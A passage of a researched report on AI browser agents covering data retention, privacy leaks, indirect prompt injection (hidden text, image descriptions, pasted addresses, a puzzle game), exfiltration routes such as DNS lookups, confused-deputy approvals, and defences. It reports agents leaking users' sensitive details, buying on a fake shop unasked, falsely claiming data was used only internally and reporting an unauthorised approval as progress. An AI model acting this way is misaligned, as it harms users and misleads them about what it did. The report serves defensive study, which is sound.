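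A server browser can accumulate logins over time, as OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes. When the agent reaches a login page, it pauses and shows the user a secure form. A separate model first checks the request for signs of phishing, the use of a fake site to collect passwords. The username and password then go directly to the remote browser without passing through the main model. The session stays open for later tasks until it expires or the user clears it. According to an earlier version of the same page, the cloud browser could not use logged-in sites at launch. Hiding the password removes only part of the risk, because the stored session cookie also bypasses the second login step, as Notebookcheck notes.

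The browser's location can also change during a task. Google says Spark may move to its remote browser if the user turns off the computer. Spark may also continue there after the user presses Stop in Chrome's side panel. To cancel the whole task, the user has to stop it in Spark.

When an agent uses a remote model, the model's provider also receives the page content. Ukani and colleagues tested eight agents, and seven worked only with a remote model. The eighth, Browser Use, could also work with a model on the user's own machine. With a local model, the page content can stay on the computer, although websites still receive everything the agent types into them.

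### What the providers store and train on

For personal accounts, OpenAI and Perplexity train on conversations unless the user opts out, while Anthropic generally needs the user's permission to do so. Google links training to a setting that some of its agent features require.

OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (March 2026) describes how users can opt out of having their data used for training. The same data controls apply to what the cloud browser reads, while some connected apps have further restrictions. OpenAI does not train on data from business and education workspaces by default. The ChatGPT agent, which is no longer available, stored screenshots. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, these stayed in the conversation until the user deleted it, and OpenAI then removed them within 90 days. A limited number of staff and contractors could view them, for example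 to investigate abuse.

If the user allows training, Anthropic's training data can include what it collects through the Chrome extension, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*. The training data excludes raw content from connectors but can include text copied from them into the conversation. Anthropic may also use conversations it has flagged for safety review, even if the user has not allowed training. BGR's *Anthropic Will Train Claude On Your Chats* reports that Anthropic keeps chats for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days otherwise. For commercial customers, Anthropic deletes computer-use screenshots within 30 days by default, according to its *What Personal Data May Be Processed by Computer Use?*.

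While Google's Keep Activity setting is on, Google saves the user's activity for 18 months by default, including information from websites visited with Gemini, and uses it to train models. Human reviewers see some of the chats, and Google keeps those for up to three years even if the user deletes the originals. With the setting off, Google keeps new chats for 72 hours and does not train on them unless the user sends feedback. But Spark's remote browser and the Google Workspace connector do not work then. The user also has to delete the remote browser's cookies separately, because turning the setting off does not remove them.

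Perplexity turns on "AI data retention" by default for its Free, Pro and Max plans, and never trains on data from Enterprise customers. Opting out affects only later data, according to Proton, which makes a competing assistant. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to privacy policies, reports that Perplexity's notice has explicitly stated since July 2026 that Comet collects browsing history. *Perplexity launches Privacy Snapshot for Comet AI browser* reported in November 2025 that passwords and other credentials stay on the user's device. It is less clear how long Perplexity keeps Comet data. According to its entry in Slack's app directory, Perplexity stores data indefinitely and deletes it on request, but this applies only to its Slack app.

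### Eight agents compared with ordinary browsers

In late 2025, Ukani and colleagues took 15 measurements of each of eight agents and found 30 privacy concerns. They counted a problem only if the agent's underlying browser did not have it on its own. For agents built on Chromium, they used Chrome as the baseline, because few people use plain Chromium. The table shows how many measurements in each category revealed a concern.

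| Agent | Total | Personal data | Dialogs | Tracking | Unsafe websites | Components |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director | 7 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Browser Use | 5 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Computer Use | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ChatGPT Agent | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Nova Act | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude for Chrome | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Comet | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
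| Project Mariner | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The totals are a poor measure of how dangerous each agent was, because seven of the 30 concerns are only that the model ran on a remote server, and each of these counts as much as an agent giving a password to a shop.

The other concern about components was Director's browser, which was 16 major versions out of date in September 2025 and had 340 publicly known flaws.

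Six agents did not warn about a test page on Google's list of phishing and malware sites. Only the two Anthropic products did, because they kept the warnings of the browsers they ran in. Without a warning, an agent may follow a link in a phishing email and ask the user to log in, and the user may assume that the agent has already checked the site.

A browser also checks a site's certificate to confirm that it has reached the real site. Director gave no warning about expired, revoked or self-signed certificates, and Browser Use gave none about revoked ones. Browser Use displayed the warning about a self-signed certificate, but its model, a version of Claude Sonnet, clicked through it to finish the task.

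To limit tracking, browsers give a company whose content is embedded on several sites separate storage on each one, so that it cannot easily recognise the same visitor across sites. Nova Act and Browser Use separated less of this storage than Chrome. Director kept data from one task to the next without telling users, who had no way to delete it. Comet blocked many trackers that Chrome would have loaded.

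To test how agents handle cookie banners, the researchers built an online shoe shop where rejecting all cookies was as easy as accepting them. Claude Computer Use, ChatGPT Agent and Browser Use with Chrome accepted the cookies only when the shop withheld the price until the visitor accepted or rejected them. Nova Act also accepted them when the banner merely covered the page. Browser Use with Chromium accepted them every time because it came with an extension that removes banners by accepting the cookies. Claude for Chrome and Director rejected the cookies when they had to choose, and Comet blocked the banner.

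The researchers also tested requests for permission to send notifications, use the webcam, create a passkey and access a third party's stored data. The only concern they counted was that Browser Use always allowed notifications. Several agents automatically granted access to third-party data, but the researchers did not count this because Chrome did the same.

### Sarah's details and the shoe shop

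An attacker can steal personal data by manipulating the agent or its software, for example with instructions hidden in a web page. The agent can also disclose data without any attack, by entering details that it should have withheld into an ordinary website. A filter that looks for malicious instructions cannot prevent such mistakes, because they involve no malicious instructions.

To measure disclosure of personal data without an attacker, Ukani and colleagues invented a user named Sarah, who lived in Madison, Wisconsin, and liked sushi. They gave the agents her email address, zip code, username and password, and asked them to find the lowest price for shoes. One version of the shop showed the price and offered a discount in return for personal data, while another hid the price until the visitor filled in a form.

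The researchers supplied Sarah's details through personalisation text, an email in a connected Gmail account, chat memory or an earlier message, and the browser's saved passwords and addresses. Each agent received the details only through the channels it supported, and received none in a control test.

| Agent | Price visible, discount offered | Price hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Director | Email, zip code, login | Email, zip code, login |
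| Claude Computer Use | Zip code, login | Email, zip code |
| Claude for Chrome | Nothing | Zip code |
| ChatGPT Agent | Nothing | Zip code |
| Comet, Nova Act, Project Mariner, Browser Use | Nothing | Nothing |

The table follows the study's appendix, which differs slightly from its main text. The summary lists ChatGPT Agent among the agents that disclosed data when the shop did not require it, but in the detailed results the agent disclosed only a zip code, which the shop required. According to the main text, Claude Computer Use disclosed the email address and login in both versions of each test. According to the appendix, it asked the user what to do in one version of each.

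Director, Claude Computer Use and Claude for Chrome then encountered forms that requested more sensitive details. Director and Claude Computer Use disclosed Sarah's age, gender, sexual orientation and race, and Director also gave her credit card number. Claude Computer Use said it would enter the card number, but a safety alert stopped it. Claude for Chrome gave only her age, and only when the price was hidden.

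Some of these disclosures are easier to defend than others. Many people would give a zip code to see a price. Sarah's message said that her username and password worked on most sites, which an agent could read as permission to try them. But nothing in the request justified sending a shop her sexual orientation or card number to find the price of a pair of shoes.

The agents took the data from what Sarah had told them in chat, except for ChatGPT Agent, which worked out the zip code from an internet address. Only three agents were tested on her saved passwords and addresses, and none disclosed them. The agents that kept her details private mostly entered made-up values such as "test@example.com" or reported that they could not find the price.

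The researchers reported 13 problems to the companies. The study records these responses up to early December 2025:

- Perplexity fixed Comet's missing phishing warnings.
- Amazon paid a reward for the same finding in Nova Act and was still investigating.
- Google gave it the second-highest priority for Project Mariner.
- OpenAI dismissed it for ChatGPT Agent.
- Anthropic asked for more information about three reports, including both disclosures of personal data.
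- Director's developer dismissed all four reports, although Director had a current browser by mid-November.
- Browser Use did not respond.

The 2025 results are weak evidence about the current versions of these products, because several have since changed. OpenAI has replaced ChatGPT Agent, and the cloud browser now checks login requests for phishing. Anthropic now says that Claude in Chrome may need the user's confirmation before entering sensitive information.

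### What a click reveals

An agent can disclose a fact through its searches and clicks without stating it. *SPILLage* (Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for affordable glucose test strips. The agent has access to messages that mention the user's diabetes, divorce and monthly income. The shop needs to know about the diabetes, but it could also learn about the divorce if the agent searched for "single mom" or clicked on a filter for recently divorced people.

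Researchers ran 180 shopping tasks on the live sites of Amazon and eBay. Each task mixed relevant facts about the user with irrelevant ones. Two kinds of agent attempted every task with each of three OpenAI models, for a total of 1,080 runs. Clicks, scrolling and other navigation disclosed irrelevant facts about five times as often as typed text did. Instructions to protect the user's privacy did not solve the problem and sometimes made it worse. Removing the irrelevant facts before the task began raised the success rate by up to 17.9%, so in these tasks protecting privacy did not make the agents less useful.

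The count of indirect disclosures is probably too high, because the language model that judged each action had the list of private facts and the agent's stated next goal, which a shop would not have. The agents also used older models (GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini).

*AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and compared each agent's choices with and without the private fact. In one task, the agent reads a trade union's membership list and learns that the user is its minutes secretary. It then goes to another site to register the user for a community event. The registration page offers a route for union members and a general route, and both work. The user has told the agent not to reveal personal details to any website, so it should take the general route. Agents that had read the list chose the union members' route in 90.3% of sessions.

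The study covered 20 kinds of private fact, with five tasks for each. All six models ran in Browser Use, and the sites contained no malicious instructions. In some sessions the agent visited only the second site, which showed how often it would choose the revealing option by chance. The researchers calculated a leakage score from the difference:

```
LS = 100 × (p_loaded − p_cold)
```

Here p_loaded is the share of sessions in which an agent that has learned the fact chooses the option that matches it, and p_cold is the share in which an agent without the fact chooses the same option. If p_loaded were 80% and p_cold were 5%, the score would be 75. The average score ranged from 53.4 for Qwen3-VL 235B to 65.7 for GPT-5.6 Luna.

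Agents that had learned the fact revealed it in 61.1% of 7,630 sessions, before the chance rate is subtracted. They chose the general option in 31.2% of sessions, while agents that had not learned the fact chose it in 87.2%. When the user had a different characteristic, agents chose the option that reveals this fact in only 1.2% of sessions, so a general preference for certain options cannot explain the result.

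Some facts leaked much more than others. Leakage scores were between 72.8 and 95.6 for personal attributes such as the user's job, account settings such as subscription level, and links to particular items such as documents, compared with 2.6 for the identity of the user's bank and 2.8 for that of the health provider. The models seem to recognise a bank or clinic as private, but not a choice that reveals the user's subscription level.

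Recognising that a fact was private did not reliably prevent the agent from disclosing it. In 1,383 sessions, the agent wrote in its notes that it would not share what it had learned, and it still revealed the fact in 56.7% of them. In one session, Claude Sonnet 5 opened the help guide for the Premium plan and then assured the user that it had used the plan's name only "internally", although the site's log had recorded which guide it opened. Agents gave such false assurances in 34.5% of the sessions with a leak.

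Shahriar and colleagues count any matching choice as a leak, which is a stricter standard than many users would apply. In the task about the user's job, the user asks for relevant resources, and a collection for doctors serves a doctor better than a general one. A single click also doesn't reliably reveal a fact about the user, since people open guides to plans they do not have. The union example is harder to justify, because the agent could have registered the user just as well through the general route.

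The average score was also higher when the task on the first site required the private fact (70.7) than when it did not (32.0). The agents wrote the fact in their notes in 93.3% of sessions when they needed it and in 25.5% when they did not. Once it was in their notes, they revealed it more than 80% of the time in both cases.

A harness could therefore reduce these leaks by removing facts from the notes before the agent moves to another site. It would have to keep the facts the task needs, such as the free evening in the calendar that the agent uses to book the restaurant. The harness in these tests kept the full history, and the researchers built the websites, so the rates could be quite different for commercial agents on real sites.

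## How text on a web page can mislead the model

Some agents gave a shoe shop personal details only because its form had fields for them. An attacker can also put text on a page that the model mistakes for an instruction, which is called indirect prompt injection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a typical case, in which an attacker sends an email with hidden instructions to forward the last month of internal messages. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the agent reads these instructions too and, if the attack succeeds, forwards the messages. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a particular victim.

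### Why the model can take page text for an instruction

The harness stores the user's request, the history and the page separately, then joins them into one sequence of tokens when it calls the model. The model calculates its next token from the whole sequence. In the restaurant example, the headings "GOAL" and "CURRENT PAGE" separated the parts, but they were only more text in that sequence. Providers also put special markers between the parts and train their models to give the user's words more weight than a page's. This makes the model less likely to obey instructions on a page, but no separate step in the calculation checks whether an instruction came from someone with the authority to give it.

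The earlier formula for choosing an action shows what the attacker can influence. The attacker usually cannot change the goal g but can add some text x to the observation o_t. The aim is to find the text that makes the attacker's preferred action, a*, as probable as possible:

```
maximise over x:   π(a* | g, h_t, o_t + x)
```

If the best text the attacker finds gives a*, the attacker's target action, a probability of 5%, the agent ignores the text in about 19 of 20 runs, so one harmless run is weak evidence that a page is safe.

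Databases had a similar weakness. A visitor could type a database command into a login form, and a carelessly written site would run it. Programmers now send the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database treats the text only as a value. Current language models have no separate channel for text that they should treat only as data.

Telling the model to ignore every instruction on a page would prevent it from completing some ordinary tasks. For example, a form may require dates in a certain format, or a user may ask the agent to follow the directions in a colleague's email. The model therefore has to judge whether an instruction serves the user's request, using text that the attacker partly wrote.

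Websites' usual protections don't help much either. Iqbal points out that sites clean visitors' comments by removing executable code, but an injected sentence contains none and passes through. The sentence can't send data by itself, but an agent that reads it can follow it as an instruction and send data using the user's logins. Computer scientists call a program in this position a "confused deputy", because it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who has none.

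### Where the text can be

Attackers can most easily plant instructions in reviews and comments, since anyone can write them. Iqbal cites cases in which hidden instructions in Reddit posts and comments led agents in public use to leak one-time login codes and credit card numbers. On pages without comments, outsiders can still place text through advertisements and other embedded material. In a post about its browser extension, Anthropic counts every web page, embedded document, advertisement and script that loads with a page as a possible carrier of malicious instructions.

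Olejnik's *Security vulnerabilities in AI-powered web browsers* collects early demonstrations of attacks on Comet and Atlas that placed text where users were less likely to notice it. One used the description attached to an image in a shared document. Readers rarely see these descriptions, but Comet read this one when the user asked for a summary. The document came from a colleague, so the user had little reason to distrust it. Another attack used an image with very faint lettering. When the user took a screenshot and asked Comet about it, Comet recognised the letters and treated them as part of the request.

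Hidden paragraphs mainly affect agents that read the page as text, and faint lettering in a picture affects those that use screenshots. A hybrid agent does both, so it is vulnerable to both kinds of text. Misleading text doesn't have to be hidden, because an agent often visits pages that the user never looks at.

Links can also carry requests to the agent. Comet used to treat these requests as if the user had typed them, but later began to switch off its tools for them. Atlas had a single bar for web addresses and requests to ChatGPT. An attacker could offer the user a string that looked like an address but contained a deliberate error and some instructions. When the user pasted it into the bar, Atlas could not open it as an address and passed the whole string to the agent as a request.

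In the last two attacks, unlike in a hostile review, the harness put the attacker's words in the place reserved for the user's request. Even a model that always obeyed the user over the page would therefore have followed them.

### Commands and ordinary deception

An attacker can mislead the agent without giving it a command. Iqbal describes a test in which researchers asked Comet to buy an Apple Watch and sent it to a fake Walmart shop. In some runs, Comet filled in the saved address and card details without asking the user and completed the purchase within seconds. The security company Guardio published this test in August 2025, using an early version of Comet.

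The fake shop would also have deceived some people. It had a product, a price and a checkout button, and the agent did what the user had asked, but on the wrong site. A filter that searches for instructions aimed at a model would find nothing suspicious. Useful evidence would include the web address or the age of the domain. A person might have hesitated over an odd logo or a price that was too low, but in the runs that ended in a purchase, the agent gave the user no chance to notice such signs.

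Legitimate sites use milder forms of deception, known as dark patterns. A shop may add insurance to the basket in advance, or make "Accept" a large button and "Decline" a faint link. In *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, Ersoy and colleagues built shopping, streaming and news sites on which they could switch each dark pattern on or off, and tested six agents with three language models. When a site contained one dark pattern, the agents fell for it 41% of the time on average. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rate for current ones may be quite different. Still, the result suggests that designs that exploit human impatience can also work on software, perhaps because agents trained to finish tasks take the most prominent route.

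Some attacks combine a false situation with instructions. In June 2026, LayerX published one called BioShocking, after a video game whose main character accepts a false reality. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a web page that presented the agent with a puzzle that rewarded wrong answers, such as a false result for two plus two. Once the agent had accepted these rules, the next step of the game was to open another address and copy the contents of a text box. That address redirected to the user's work repository on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, and the agent copied login credentials and sent them to the attacker.

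All six tools that LayerX tested did this, and none reported the theft as a breach of its rules. The tools were ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark Browser, Sigma Browser and Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome. A person might also have played the game, but would probably have stopped on seeing a private repository instead of a puzzle.

The credentials were in a harmless file that LayerX had prepared, and the demonstration shows that the attack can work but does not measure how often it succeeds. The tested versions are also older than the publication date suggests. In *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach*, Horne (2026) reports that LayerX informed the companies between October 2025 and January 2026. According to LayerX, OpenAI fixed the problem in Atlas, while Anthropic tried to fix it but failed. Perplexity closed the report without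 making a change, and the makers of Fellou, Genspark and Sigma did not reply.

### Attack success rates of current models

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures for browser use. The card for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 1, 2026, describes 110 test environments that did not appear in the model's training. In each one, the agent always encountered an attack, in a screenshot or in the text of a page, and a program checked whether the attack succeeded. Professional testers had developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic then ran each attack unchanged ten times against the newer models in Claude Cowork.

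The table gives the share of the 1,100 attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of environments in which at least one did.

| Model | Extra safeguards off | Auto mode on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.28% (2) | 0% (0) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.09% (7) | 0% (0) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% (10) | 0% (0) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.04% (18) | 0.09% (1) |

Auto mode combines two safeguards. Anthropic's injection probes examine incoming content before the model acts on it, and a separate classifier blocks dangerous actions before they run. Cowork always runs the probes, so no user has the unprotected version. The table has no figure for users who leave auto mode off and so have only the probes.

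Even the figures without these safeguards combine results from more than one model. When a filter for cybersecurity or biology stops a request to Fable 5.1, an older Claude model answers instead. An older model answered in about 16% of attempts, and those attempts produced 21 of the 29 successful attacks. Attacks therefore succeeded in roughly 12% of the attempts with an older model and under 1% of the rest. The two groups may have contained different kinds of attack, so the older models don't necessarily explain the whole difference.

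Zero successes in 1,100 attempts is a good result, but it doesn't show that the true rate is zero. If the true rate were 0.27% and every attempt were independent, about one in twenty tests of this size would still have no successes. Ten attempts with the same attack aren't independent, so the uncertainty is larger.

New attacks can also change a model's score. Anthropic's card for Opus 5, published in July 2026, reported large gains in resistance to prompt injection, including in browser use. The Decoder reported that no attack on the model's browser agent had succeeded in 129 scenarios and suggested that the problem might be solved. Less than six weeks later, newer attacks succeeded against the same model in 2.09% of attempts with the extra safeguards off.

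The table describes the generation before the newest one, because Anthropic has since released stronger models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 states that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test in the card, though it also warns of a greater tendency to follow some malicious instructions. Claude Fable 5.2 followed in November, and its card also has a section on injection, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

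OpenAI has disclosed much less. VentureBeat reported in June 2026 that the system card for GPT-5.5 contained only one number for prompt injection, a robustness score of 0.963, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4. If the score is the share of attacks that failed, the share that succeeded rose from 0.2% to 3.7%. For GPT-5.6, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports few failures when attacks came directly through the chat and more when they came through tools and outside content, which is closer to a browser agent's situation. OpenAI writes in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that the model handles harmful requests in agentic settings more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol. Those requests come from users who want to do harm, so the improvement is not evidence about prompt injection.

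Google's model card for Gemini 3 discussed prompt injection among its safeguards but gave no success rate, according to VentureBeat. A figure for a later model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, comes from a test by the security company Gray Swan. The test has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks that Gray Swan selected from public competitions because they worked against several models. It covers coding, tool use and operating a computer through its screen, but has no separate category for browsers.

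| Model | Result | Setting | Scenarios | Attacker adapts to the model | Tries | Extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% of attempts | Browser | 110 | No | 10 | Off |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% of attempts | Browser | 110 | No | 10 | On |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% within 15 tries | Coding, tools, computer use | 37 | No | 15 | Off |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% within 15 tries | Coding, tools, computer use | 37 | No | 15 | Unknown |
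| GPT-5.5 | Robustness of 0.963 | One type of use | Not disclosed | No | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

Only the two Gray Swan results can be used to compare companies, and the comparison is imperfect. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without special protection against injection, but it tested other companies' models through their public services, which may have had some. If such protection helped Gemini, the gap between the models is larger than it looks. The other companies' models mostly scored between 24% and 53%. The overall figure for Fable 5.1 is probably too favourable for browser agents, because 4.1% of attacks succeeded within 15 tries when the model operated a computer through its screen.

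GPT-5.5's 0.963 and Claude's 2.64% are not comparable. VentureBeat warned against a similar comparison with the 31.5% that Anthropic reported for an earlier Claude model in 129 browser environments. The attacker in that test adapted to the model, whereas OpenAI used known attacks. Comparing results from different versions of the same test can also mislead. Opus 5 scored 2.0% within 15 tries on Gray Swan's earlier set of attacks and 4.8% on the enlarged set.

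### Defences in the model and its input

Developers can train the model to resist known attacks. Anthropic puts injections into simulated web pages during reinforcement learning and rewards the model for recognising them and carrying on with the user's task. OpenAI trained a second model to invent attacks on the Atlas agent and then trained the agent against the successful ones.

Such training lowers the success rate, but it's hard to say how well the resistance carries over to new kinds of attack. Anthropic's coding tests give some idea. They use Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that was trained on the 40 test scenarios and gets 200 tries in each. In 2026 Gray Swan trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded against each model with reasoning switched on.

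| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, probes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |

Opus 5 looked much safer than either Fable model against the earlier attacker but did worst of all against the stronger one. A low attack success rate therefore depends as much on the attacker as on the model. Anthropic calls the stronger test highly permissive, since real attackers seldom know the exact task or get hundreds of unnoticed tries. The coding results can't stand in for browser results, but they show how much the rate can change when someone puts more effort into the attack.

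Fable 5.1 may resist attacks better than its row suggests. Every successful attack in its test with the stronger attacker went through the older fallback model, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a success. However, Gray Swan had trained the earlier version of Shade on older Claude models, and an attacker trained directly on Fable 5.1 might succeed.

Another approach is for the harness to surround untrusted page content with markers and instruct the model to treat everything between them as information only. The model still has to follow that instruction, so this makes it less likely to obey commands in the page but doesn't rule it out. A stricter version hides or restricts the untrusted parts before the model makes its plan, which requires identifying them correctly. Iqbal cites results for one such system, Untrusted Content Masking, in which the site's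 owner or a language model labels the regions with outside content. Attacks succeeded 0% of the time when the labels were right. One wrongly labelled element raised the rate to 6%, close to the 8% for a defence that relied on instructions to the model. Labelling mistakes seem likely on real pages, since browsers treat so much third-party content as the site's own.

Classifiers are separate programs or models that look for signs of an attack. Anthropic's probes do this for everything a tool returns, including web pages. They reduced the stronger attacker's success rate by about four fifths against Opus 5, but only by about a fifth against Sonnet 5. With the probes on, the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios against Fable 5.1. In a separate test of computer use with 14 scenarios, the probes didn't change the attack success rate against Fable 5.1, which was already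 0.07% without them.

Anthropic got similar results in an earlier browser test, in November 2025. It let an adaptive attacker make 100 tries in each environment, combining techniques that had worked before. The success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 was 8.0% for the model alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. Anthropic wrote that even 1% was a meaningful risk and that no browser agent was immune.

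A classifier has the same difficulty as the model it protects, because it also has to infer from the content whether someone is trying to misuse the model. But its job is narrower and it has no task to finish, which may make it harder to mislead. The second half of auto mode checks the action instead of the page, so an attacker has to get past both checks. Fixed rules can also check actions without relying on a model's judgement.

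In December 2025, OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams and social engineering, and wrote that it was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The Claude results since then make this view look somewhat pessimistic about how far developers can reduce successful attacks, since known attacks now rarely succeed against the best-protected products. But the results don't refute it, because attacks from the stronger version of Shade often succeeded against models that had previously done well, and no developer can test every sentence that an attacker might write. The comparison with scams also covers cases such as the fake Walmart shop, where separating commands from page content more reliably would not have helped.

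### Many exposures

Even a small success rate matters for an agent that works every day. If each exposure to an attack succeeds with probability p, and the exposures are independent, the chance that at least one of n exposures succeeds is:

```
P = 1 − (1 − p)^n
```

The term (1 − p)^n is the chance that every attack fails. With a rate of 1% and 100 exposures, the result is:

```
1 − 0.99^100 = 1 − 0.366 = 0.634
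```

The user therefore has about a 63% chance of facing at least one successful attack. If attacks succeed in 0.1% of exposures, the chance over 100 exposures falls to 9.5%.

An exposure is an encounter with hostile text. If one page in 10,000 contained an attack, an agent would have to read about a million pages to have 100 exposures. None of the tests above measured how common attacks are on the pages that people's agents visit, so we can't use the calculation to estimate an ordinary user's yearly risk.

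The exposures may not be independent either. A model that resists a certain text once will probably resist it again, so attacks often succeed or fail together. In Anthropic's browser test, Fable 5.1 faced ten attempts in each of 110 environments, and 2.64% of the attempts succeeded. If every attempt had carried that risk independently, about 26 environments should have had at least one success. Only 10 did, and they accounted for all 29 successes. For a user who meets the same few attacks repeatedly, the formula gives too high a figure.

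Other circumstances make it too low. An attacker who can observe failures will change the text, so each failure may make the next attempt more likely to succeed. Suppose the rate is 1% for the first 20 exposures and then rises to 3% because the attacker has found a better wording. The chance of at least one success in 100 exposures becomes 1 − 0.99^20 × 0.97^80, or about 93%. The rate can also rise without a new wording if text from one page enters the agent's memory and makes the agent more likely to follow the attacker's text on the next page.

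When an attack reaches many users, the likely number of victims depends on whether their agents respond independently. Suppose it reaches a thousand agents, each with a 1% chance of following its instructions. The expected number of victims is ten either way. If the agents respond independently, the actual number will usually be close to ten. But if they all run the same model and respond in the same way, there is a 99% chance of no victims and a 1% chance of a thousand.

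## Which combinations of parts make theft and unwanted actions possible

A model that follows an attacker's instruction can do only what the rest of the agent allows. An attacker can make a model that only writes answers give a wrong one, but if the model can also open web addresses and read the user's email, the same instruction can cause the user to lose an account. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in January 2026, sorts these possibilities by where data comes from and where it can go.

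### Four zones and the flows between them

Trail of Bits divides an agent and its surroundings into four trust zones, which deserve different degrees of trust:

- The chat context holds the conversation, the history of steps and the agent's other local data.
- Third-party servers run the model, unless it runs on the user's own machine.
- Browsing origins are the websites the user deals with, each with its own private data about the user.
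- The external network is the rest of the internet, including pages and documents that an attacker controls.

Each of the agent's tools moves data between zones. Trail of Bits names four kinds of flow that an attacker can use.

| Flow | From | To | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection | External network | Chat context | The agent reads a stranger's web page or PDF |
| Context in | Browsing origins | Chat context, and often the model's provider | The agent opens the user's mailbox |
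| Reverse context in | Chat context | Browsing origins | The agent logs the user in to a site |
| Context out | Chat context | External network | The agent opens an address or submits a form |

Ordinary tasks need these flows too. To book the restaurant, the agent reads strangers' reviews, opens the user's calendar and sends a name and telephone number to a reservations company. The danger comes from certain combinations:

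```
hostile text                                    ->  false answers
hostile text + outgoing channel                 ->  leaked conversation
hostile text + outgoing channel + private data  ->  leaked accounts
hostile text + logged-in session + clicks       ->  forged actions
```

Hostile text alone lets an attacker choose what the agent tells the user. Trail of Bits placed such text in a document on GitHub and in a PDF. Agents that read it said Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon or recommended a company that does not exist. The text also gave the model a harmless description to use if the user asked for a summary, so the user had little chance of noticing.

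An outgoing channel lets the attacker receive data as well. The simplest channel is a web address. When an agent opens an address, the server receives the whole address, so an attacker who gets the model to put the user's name in it can read the name in the server's records. Some agents could open only approved sites, which restricted this channel, but Trail of Bits found ways around the restriction. A browser looks up a site's network address before opening the site, and someone who can watch these look-ups can read data included in the site's name, even if no such site exists. Data also leaked through Google searches that included very rare terms, which an attacker can monitor with Google's tools for site owners.

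The conversation may contain little of value, but the leak becomes more serious when the agent can fetch private data for the attacker, as it can when it reuses the user's cookies. In one demonstration, the agent opened a site where the user was logged in, read the user's name and sent it out. In another, it searched for nearby restaurants, worked out the user's city from the results and sent that out.

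A single site can supply both the hostile text and the private data. Trail of Bits sent an Instagram user a direct message containing instructions for the user's browser agent. When the user asked for a summary of the page, the agent collected the names of contacts and parts of other messages for the attacker. A rule against moving data between sites might not have prevented this, because the agent could also send the data back through Instagram's own chat.

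"Reverse context in" allows a less obvious attack. A hostile page had the agent open a login link that silently logged the user in to the attacker's account. The user might then enter private information there, believing the account was their own. An attacker could also fill the user's browsing history with illegal websites.

Trail of Bits does not name the products, because their vendors declined to coordinate the disclosure, and it gives no success rates. The demonstrations are good evidence that these combinations worked in real browsers, but they don't show how often they worked or which current products remain vulnerable.

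### Forged actions and the confused deputy

An attacker who only wants the agent to act in the user's name doesn't need to receive any data. If the agent approves a request or transfers money, the harm occurs on the website's server.

*The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) explains such cases through the "confused deputy", a term from the computer scientist Norm Hardy. Hardy's example was a compiler, a program that translates code. It had permission to write to a billing file and also let users choose where to save its output. A user who had no right to change the billing file could name it as the output file, and the compiler would overwrite it. The permission came from one party and the file name from another, and the compiler never checked whether the user was allowed to change the file.

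A browser agent acts with the permissions of the user's logged-in session, but a web page can influence which request it approves, which button it presses or which address it enters. Websites already check that requests come from their own forms, to stop other sites from making the browser send requests with the user's cookies. An agent manipulated by another page still passes this check because it opens the genuine form and presses the genuine button.

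Hossen tested this with agents built on Browser Use. In one scenario, the user asked only for a summary of a page about exporting billing data. A two-sentence note on the page said that the export could not go ahead until someone cleared an access review. The review was on a different origin, and its only button gave an outside program access to the user's account. In the other, the user asked the agent to complete any pending setup tasks in a guide, and the guide contained an outside address where the service would send all future billing events.

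Agents using Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 completed the unauthorised action in all 73 attack runs. In 92 runs where the page had a harmless note instead, they never attempted the action. GPT-5.5 reported one approval to the user as progress. After Hossen told Claude Haiku 4.5 that only the user's task could authorise access, 7 of 10 attacks in the first scenario still succeeded. In another test, the user authorised access to one account and the page requested access to a different one. Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to approve the page's request in all five runs, while GPT-5.5 never did.

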